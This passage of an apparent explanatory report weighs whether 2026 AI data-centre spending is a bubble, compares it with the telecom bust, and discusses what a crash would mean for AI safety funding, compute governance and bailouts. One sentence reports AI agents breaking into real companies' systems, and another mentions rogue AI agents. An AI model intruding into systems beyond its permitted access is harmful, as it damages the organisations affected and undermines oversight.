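| American telecoms, 1996–2001 | More than $500bn | About $2tn of market value and nearly 500,000 jobs | Fibre-optic cable that later carried much more traffic |
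| AI data centres | $720–740bn by four companies in 2026 | Unknown | Buildings and power connections for decades, chips for perhaps three to seven years |

Michael Powell, then head of the Federal Communications Commission, described the telecom losses to the US Senate in July 2002. WorldCom, a telephone company with more than $100 billion of assets, had filed for bankruptcy that month. By one widely quoted estimate from 2001, companies were using less than 3 per cent of their fibre. New owners later bought much of the unused fibre cheaply.

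A railway or fibre cable is still useful if customers take ten years to arrive, but if demand for AI arrived five years late, most of the equipment bought in 2026 would be obsolete. If all four companies divide their spending as Google does, only about $256 billion of their $730 billion is going on longer-lived assets. But the short lives of chips would also help to clear a glut. If companies stopped buying them, their spare capacity would wear out in a few years, whereas the surplus fibre of 2001 stayed in the ground and held prices down.

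### Why the data centres may still pay

Much of the capacity already has customers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI ran short of it in the third quarter. A glut would have made chips cheap and easy to rent. In November, Nvidia reported very strong demand and raised its revenue forecast for 2027 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). South Korea, a large producer of memory chips, recorded exports of $121.64 billion that month, more than twice the total a year earlier (Associated Press, 2026, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*).

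Chip sales are weaker evidence than a shortage of computing, however, because they measure how much capacity is being built, not how much is used. Telecom equipment sold very well in 1999, shortly before the telecom crash. Even the shortage only shows that demand exceeded the capacity available in 2026. Data centres that companies ordered that year will open in 2027 and 2028, when the balance between supply and demand could be different.

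Revenue has grown much faster than in most industries. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $18.2 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, an increase of 48 per cent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company's cloud division could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double its size, and reach a trillion dollars of yearly revenue in five to ten years. Jassy has an interest in defending Amazon's spending, and nearly a fifth of the division's order backlog comes from Anthropic, so the forecast depends partly on Anthropic's growth.

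The hyperscalers can also afford mistakes that would have ruined a telecom company. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow. That figure is shrinking, but they could restore it by ordering fewer chips. Excess capacity at these companies would probably mean years of poor returns for shareholders. It would be much more dangerous for companies that had borrowed expecting the hyperscalers to keep buying or renting.

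Better models give customers new reasons to buy. The Bank of England noted in November 2026 that frontier capabilities had kept growing since July, particularly among AI agents and open-weight models. An agent that can do a day's skilled work is worth far more than a chatbot that drafts emails, and it uses much more computing power. But better models do not guarantee revenue for the companies that paid for the data centres. If free models are nearly as good, competition will push prices down and customers will keep most of the benefit.

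The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about five- to tenfold a year. When a price falls fivefold, customers have to buy five times as much for revenue to stay the same, and fifteen times as much for it to triple. So far, demand has grown fast enough for the labs' revenue to rise while prices fell. Believers in the boom are betting that this will continue for several more years.

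### What financial authorities have warned of

Official warnings have shifted from share prices towards debt. In 2025 the Bank of England's *All chips in!* reported that the median AI company was valued at 31 times its expected profits for the next year, compared with 19 times for the wider index. To justify the difference, AI companies' profits would have to grow by about 63 per cent relative to other companies' profits. If AI companies' profits grew 20 per cent a year and the others' grew 8 per cent, this would take between four and five years, so the premium depended on a long but not absurd period of faster growth.

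In December 2025 the Bank of England judged American share valuations to be near their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) also cited industry estimates that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure in five years, with about half coming from outside financing, mostly debt. SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, repeated the warning about valuations to G20 finance ministers in August 2026, writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system.

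By 1 October 2026, AI companies had issued about $450 billion of debt that year, according to a Bank of England figure cited in Dina (2026), *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The Bank expected bond sales by hyperscalers alone to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government.

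The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, put the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. The commitments include leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that support other companies' borrowing. Much of the $4 trillion falls due over many years, so it does not show that any hyperscaler is close to failure. The Bank worries that lenders and investors cannot easily tell who would bear a loss. The report called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread to another. It also found that the autumn's falls in AI shares had done little damage to other markets and that Britain's financial system had held up well.

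A year earlier, in October 2025, the International Monetary Fund was less worried. Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that the boom might end like the dot-com bubble but was less likely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not paying for it with debt. That reason is now much weaker. In January 2026 economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, reported in *Financing the AI boom* that companies were shifting from cash flow to debt to fund it, including private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

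None of these institutions has predicted a crash. Their job is to identify what could go wrong, and people blame them much more for missing a crisis than for warning of one that never comes, so their debt figures are more informative than the number of their warnings. Those figures mostly concern borrowers who might be unable to pay, and are little help in judging whether the data centres will be used.

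### The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

American share prices reached a record on 6 October and then fell for nearly two months, with many swings. According to Bomey's figures, Nvidia had lost 47.5 per cent by 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9 per cent and the S&P 500 11.6 per cent.

| Date | News | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | OpenAI's annualised revenue turns out to be almost $50bn, not $70bn | Nasdaq Composite down 1.25% |
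| 5 November | Voters have just backed limits on data centres | S&P 500 down 4.4% |
| 20 November | Anthropic's shares fall on their second day of trading | S&P 500 down 3.7%, Nvidia down 14% |
| 1 December | AI shares have recovered part of their losses | S&P 500 5.3% below its record, Nvidia about 34% below |
| 4 December | OpenAI reportedly misses its revenue target | S&P 500 down 1.5%, Nvidia down 7.8% |

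There were doubts about AI revenue from the start. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026) reports that the fall on 8 October followed the lower OpenAI figure, although share futures recovered the next morning. Later falls had several causes at once. Investors feared higher interest rates and slower construction after the midterm elections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a personal scandal that raised questions about Chinese access to the company's chips. On 20 November, Reuters reported that American regulators were examining Nvidia's accounts.

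That day ended the S&P 500's worst week in more than 18 months (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*). Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 per cent but stayed above the price at which the company had sold them. A BNP Paribas strategist said investors were selling in panic as they tried to judge whether enthusiasm for AI had peaked (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). Most analysts expected the fall to pass. Of the 14 comparable falls since 1983 in a study by the broker E*Trade, five became bear markets, usually defined as drops of at least 20 per cent.

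Prices recovered for a while, helped by Huang's surprise return to Nvidia. Nvidia's shares rose by about a quarter between 20 November and 1 December. A company's long-term prospects seldom change that much in two weeks, so such swings suggest that investors were very unsure what AI companies were worth. They do not show whether the high or the low price was more accurate.

The renewed fall on 4 December was concentrated in AI. The technology sector lost more than 3.8 per cent, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, fell about 12 per cent. More of the S&P 500's shares rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). SoftBank, an early investor in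 OpenAI, had swung from a 15 per cent gain to a 7 per cent loss in one day in Tokyo.

The news about OpenAI again explained only part of the fall in share prices. Senators had questioned Huang the day before, and Semafor reported that Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. New figures showed that American employers had unexpectedly cut jobs in November. The falls in CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank shares fit the news about OpenAI best, because all three companies depend heavily on AI spending or on OpenAI itself. Nvidia's shares could have fallen without that news, given the Senate questioning and the filing delay.

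These price movements are most relevant to the claim that AI shares were too expensive. By early December, investors had decided that many of them were, at least at October's prices. The movements are much weaker evidence of excess capacity, because a fall in a company's share price does not mean its data centres are being used less.

Lenders were also becoming more demanding. SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company, had to offer 8.3 per cent to sell $32 billion of debt. An analyst quoted by Lichtenberg thought that money was becoming scarce for weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave. This supports the claim that some borrowers could get into trouble, though SpaceX was still able to borrow that much, and a high interest rate does not mean that a borrower is close to missing a payment.

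### How far OpenAI missed its target

The reports of 4 December trace back to one Wall Street Journal article, so their number adds nothing to its reliability. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. One of them said that this was about 20 per cent below the company's internal forecast for the quarter, as 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, explains. The forecast would then have been about

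$50 billion ÷ 0.8 = $62.5 billion

Other evidence supports the September figure. A source confirmed it to Reuters in October, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had given about the same number on a call. Only the Journal's sources support the claim that revenue then stopped growing, though OpenAI did not publicly dispute it. The company replied that its advertising business was growing fast and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That doubling came before the two months in question, so it does not rebut the Journal's report.

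Annualised revenue can also mislead. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure, and companies may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even a single good day. A company can report a record quarter after its sales have stopped growing. If OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year, it will earn $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25 per cent more than in the third, because revenue was still rising during the third quarter.

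OpenAI may also come close to an earlier, lower target, its July projection of about $36 billion in revenue for 2026. It began the year at a pace of about $5 billion a quarter, then took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If the first quarter brought in between $5 billion and $6.7 billion and the fourth brings in $12.5 billion, the total for the year will be $34–36 billion. OpenAI seems to have raised its expectations after a strong third quarter and then fallen short of them.

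The shortfall does not threaten OpenAI's ability to pay its bills in 2027. The company had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September and expects to burn about $40 billion next year. If revenue stayed $12.5 billion a year below plan and OpenAI cut no costs, it would burn about $52.5 billion a year, which its cash would cover for more than two years. But OpenAI reportedly has about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, and it has had trouble raising $20 billion from investors, even after lowering its asking valuation. Two flat months are therefore a greater risk to a borrower that relies on OpenAI's rent in 2029 than to one that needs it only until 2027.

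The miss is weaker evidence that the industry is building too much, because OpenAI's customers may have gone to its rivals. The Journal's sources blamed a poor response to GPT-6.2. Forlini notes that Google's new Neon model was gaining users and that Anthropic had won many business customers. Rivals that win OpenAI's customers will need chips to serve them, and could take over some of the capacity that OpenAI no longer wants. Excess capacity would be the better explanation if Anthropic's and Google's AI sales also stalled and chip rents fell much faster than the chips' age would justify.

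## What a crash would do to safety and governance

Nvidia's share price nearly halved in autumn 2026, but labs kept training models. In a crash, investors and lenders would withdraw for so long that companies would have to cancel data centres and labs would have to cut spending. People worried about AI risk disagree about whether to hope for a crash. It would slow the growth of compute, but it could also weaken safety work and concentrate control of powerful models.

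### The case for welcoming a crash

Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that labs short of money would struggle to fight off restrictions, because a crisis would distract their executives, journalists would turn on companies they had admired, and the waste would anger the public. At AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, Ellen coordinates work on stopping or pausing AI.

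Remmelt also bet on a crash by the end of 2026, at odds that implied a 17 per cent chance. Remmelt and Marcus set out the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. A crash requires at least two of three events: annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue falls below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than forty times its threshold, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost. Yet some of the political weakness that Remmelt hoped for came without a crash, as voters backed limits on data centres in November while the labs were reporting record revenue.

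A crash would also give safety and governance work more time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the fivefold yearly growth in training compute to slow substantially if investments fail to earn revenue, leaving progress more dependent on better algorithms. *A bursting bubble would be great for AI*, an opinion piece reposted by Telecomlive, instead welcomes a crash because scarce funding would force companies to build models that need fewer chips and less power. Such savings would help the industry recover, but they would also make dangerous models cheaper to train.

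### The case for fearing one

A crash could discredit the people who warn about AI. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects AI progress to survive a market crash because funders have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. But experts on frontier AI policy built their reputations by predicting faster progress than others did. Politicians might take a crash as proof that these experts had exaggerated, even if models kept improving. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* adds that the public may come to see warnings about AI as marketing, since OpenAI used talk of danger to excite investors.

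Leicht's argument was stronger in 2025, when politicians had mostly forecasts to rely on. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, and politicians would still have that evidence if share prices fell.

Safety groups outside the labs could lose money as well as influence. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that many donors to AI safety hold shares in AI companies and could lose half their capital. Political campaigns could lose funding too, since Anthropic is Public First's main donor.

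In *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, Blakeley (2026) expects the largest technology companies to gain power from a bust. In the race model described earlier, fewer competitors usually means a lower risk of disaster, but the model leaves out what two or three owners might do with that power.

A lab would be most tempted by risk-shifting just before it failed, when releasing an undertested model could look like its shareholders' best chance of recovery. No frontier lab has yet been close enough to failure to test this prediction.

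### Empty buildings and cheap chips

New construction would stop first. Computing hardware makes up more than two-thirds of a site's cost, so a developer with a finished but empty building could still avoid most of the expense by not buying the hardware. Sites that already had their chips would probably open. Computing capacity would therefore keep growing for months after new orders stopped.

Owners would keep running installed chips as long as the chips earned more than their electricity and upkeep cost. On the earlier figures, a chip-hour costs a little under $2 in total but only about 16 cents in electricity, so rental prices could fall a long way before owners switched machines off. At 50 cents per chip-hour, the training run of 10^26 operations that was estimated earlier at $187 million would cost about $47 million.

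Some AI data centres might be hard to reuse after a crash. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer, for its article *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, that they are poorly suited to storage and ordinary computing and are often far from users. A reader replied that distance matters little for chatbots. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer.

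Cheap computing would help newcomers less than cheap fibre did after the telecom bust. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who argues that a glut of three-year-old chips would not threaten companies that can afford the newest ones. A lab with long contracts would not benefit much either. Anthropic, for example, would still owe Google and Amazon their agreed minimums while rivals rented similar machines for less.

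A wave of bankruptcies could also undermine compute governance. Regulators can monitor a few hyperscalers fairly easily, but creditors seeking the highest price for repossessed chips may sell them in small lots to many buyers. Export controls would still apply, but inspectors would have to track far more owners. A chip registry would be much easier to set up before such sales than after.

### How much AI progress would slow

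Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect AI agents. Their measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that compute improves models in two ways: labs train larger models, and they run more experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow together, then in the long run

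growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant estimated from past data. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. METR, which measures time horizons, reported in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. Halving the growth rate of compute would stretch that to 7.2 months.

The study applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, which slowed after about 2028 without any crash. It projected that models would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. Progress has since been faster than the study assumed, so those dates are outdated, but the four-year delay shows how much even an orderly slowdown could matter.

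As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This supports the first of the two channels but cannot show that experiments need ever more compute.

The model also assumes that researchers' labour, human or AI, never limits progress. That excludes the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. The formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt gives labour a large role, so a lab that lost half its research compute but kept its researchers would make software progress only about 27 per cent more slowly:

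1 − 0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.27

The effect of a crash therefore depends largely on whether it reduces compute once or slows compute growth for years. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* guessed that a burst might leave the largest models of 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. If compute normally grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about eight months. If growth stayed slower, the delay would lengthen every year.

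Some slowing may happen without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will want to see returns from each round of building before they pay for the next, and that larger projects will take longer.

A slowdown at the frontier would also give followers time to catch up, since the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling. That requirement would probably fall more slowly than before, because the crash would slow research into better methods too.

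A crash might hurt China less than the United States. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China's investment concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that a bust would speed up China's rise. A crash confined to American labs would resemble a pause by the United States alone, but without the security rules or international talks that might accompany a deliberate pause.

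### Three labs in the same downturn

Suppose revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic halved and investors refused to provide more money. Anthropic had about $212 billion from its cash reserves and stock market listing. Its revenue would be $34 billion a year, half its rate in the third quarter of 2026. That would be about $37 billion less than its scheduled compute payments in the first year and about $83 billion less in each year after that. The $212 billion would cover the gap for roughly three years, or less after staff and other costs.

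OpenAI would have less time. It spent about $21 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, with revenue of $5 billion a quarter, it would lose roughly $64 billion a year. Its $130 billion in cash would last about two years if costs stayed flat, but its contracts require it to spend more. OpenAI would have to cut spending or ask suppliers for better terms well before the money ran out.

Google DeepMind could carry on much longer. Alphabet could have avoided its negative free cash flow in the third quarter by cutting capital spending by about 18 per cent. Alphabet could also buy other companies' unfinished sites and hire their researchers. Google DeepMind might therefore end a crash in a stronger position, unless Alphabet's managers cut the lab's budget.

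Suppliers often have good reason to renegotiate. If OpenAI owed Oracle $10 billion in rent and a new tenant would pay only $4 billion, Oracle would gain by accepting anything above $4 billion. Stability AI, which makes image generators, reached such a deal in 2024. New investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of debts and released it from another $300 million of future bills.

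Nvidia could end up bearing some of OpenAI's losses. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) describes a possible guarantee for the Ohio campus. If Nvidia signed it, OpenAI's lenders could ask Nvidia to pay, so they would have less reason to offer OpenAI easier terms.

### What companies cut in 2022 and 2023

The last technology downturn gives some idea of what a crash would do to safety staff. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, leaving it with about $13 billion of debt. Within days the company dismissed about half its 7,500 employees, and Musk said it was losing more than $4 million a day. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, said his department lost only about 15 per cent of its staff in those layoffs.

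Later cuts went much deeper. Australia's eSafety Commissioner found that by May 2023 the number of trust and safety engineers at X had fallen from 279 to 55, and the number of moderators on staff from 107 to 51. The number of contract moderators fell by only 12 per cent. X took 20 per cent longer to respond to reports about public posts and 75 per cent longer to respond to reports about private messages. Musk cut the whole workforce by about 80 per cent, so safety engineers lost their jobs at roughly the same rate as everyone else. Some of the cuts also reflected Musk's views on moderation.

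Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023. By March it had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft said it still had a separate Office of Responsible AI and had added people to do such work in its product teams. Competition explains this cut better than a shortage of money, because Microsoft was highly profitable at the time and a manager had told the ethics team that executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

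Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13 per cent of its staff, in November 2022, after Mark Zuckerberg wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. Two months earlier, it had disbanded a team of about two dozen people who looked for potential harms in its products. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company.

These teams dealt mainly with harmful posts and unfair algorithms, so they are an imperfect guide to how research on catastrophic risk would fare. A lab in financial trouble would also save little by cutting safety compute, which at Anthropic costs about 2 per cent as much as the compute payments scheduled for the coming year. Specialist staff may be more likely to be cut, because a company can dissolve a small team without interrupting a product.

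### How larger firms absorbed struggling start-ups

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a personal chatbot, but never found a profitable business. The following March, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its 70 employees, and agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license its models. In June 2024 Amazon hired the leaders and much of the staff of Adept, which said that continuing to build its own models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. Two months later, Google paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI.

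In each case the larger firm took people and technology without buying the company, so the start-up's governance did not come with them. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, but its former staff now worked for an ordinary corporation. If most of Anthropic's researchers moved to Google, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect Anthropic's directors, but the company would no longer do much frontier work. Competition authorities can still review such deals. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger, then cleared it.

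The buyers made these deals during a boom. In a crash, they would have less money and many more failing companies to choose from. Some labs might find no buyer for the company and have to sell their model weights in bankruptcy, or might lose security staff while thieves still wanted the models.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's data-centre investments, covering some of the losses if they failed. She soon said that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. Bloomberg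 Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that officials had confirmed anonymously that the administration had no plans for a backstop.

OpenAI had nevertheless asked the White House for other help in a letter that October, proposing to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit was worth 35 per cent of eligible investment. If it covered the whole of a $44 billion site, taxpayers would contribute about $15 billion whether or not the site later failed, whereas a guarantee costs them nothing unless the borrower defaults.

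Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), suspected that OpenAI was entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Albergotti (2025) answered in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is too big to fail in the way a bank is. Sacks made the related argument that America had at least five frontier labs, so others would replace one that failed. That argument works if a single lab fails because of its own bad decisions, but a crash could put all of them in trouble at once.

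The government has since helped indirectly. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will sell its power to Microsoft. In a bust, state regulators could also pass some of the losses on to electricity customers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some utilities would probably ask for this.

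In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). A month later Altman proposed that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). He presented the idea as a way to share AI's benefits, not as a request for rescue. By October Trump was still saying only "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

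A stake would give the government a conflict of interest. In the same interview, Trump threatened penalties for rogue AI agents, but enforcing them could reduce the value of the government's shares. Five per cent of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $75 billion, so a suspension that lowered its share price by a tenth would cost the public fund $7.5 billion.

### Moral hazard and safety conditions

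Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion for a data centre that is equally likely to return $16 billion or $2 billion. The project loses $1 billion on average, so a careful lender would refuse. If the government guarantees the loan and the lab puts in none of its own money, the lab gains an average of $3 billion before interest and taxpayers lose an average of $4 billion. Even without a formal promise, lenders who expect a rescue will charge too little for risky loans.

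Several critics therefore want politicians to rule out a bailout in advance. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse one, and *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) calls on policymakers to prepare to resist the industry's demands. Such promises are hard to keep once a crash threatens pensions and jobs.

If the government rescued a failing lab, it could gain unusual power over safety, because a lab that needs money within weeks will accept terms it would otherwise fight. Officials could release funds in stages, each on the condition that the lab secures its model weights, gives outside evaluators access and limits its use of AI to build successor models. They could also wipe out the existing shareholders, which would greatly reduce the moral hazard of a bailout.

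Past rescues suggest that such conditions can be short-lived. In June 2009 ten large American banks repaid $68 billion of crisis aid, partly to escape limits on executives' pay. When the government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it dropped some conditions on earlier grants and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Officials would have to draft safety terms before a crisis and ensure that they outlast the loan, perhaps through a change to the lab's charter. Instead of rescuing a bankrupt lab, the government could pay for only the most urgent protections, such as guarding its weights and monitoring its agents.

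### Why the cause of the crash matters

| What ends the boom | Effect on AI progress | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| New models disappoint | Slows for technical reasons | More time, but warnings lose credibility |
| Lenders withdraw while models keep improving | Slows most at labs that need new money | Danger keeps growing under fewer owners |
| Cheap rival models push prices down | Continues and spreads | Leading labs have less money for safety as more people gain access |
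| A serious AI accident | Depends on how governments respond | Warnings gain credibility, but after the harm |

Remmelt's hopes fit the first case best. If models stopped improving, a crash would remove money from a technology that had become less urgent to control. If credit dried up instead, an AI lab could run short of money for testing just as it came close to building a much more dangerous model. In both cases, investors might pull out because they feared losing their money, so politicians should not take falling share prices as evidence that AI has stopped advancing. Tests of the newest models would be a far better guide, if there was still funding for them.
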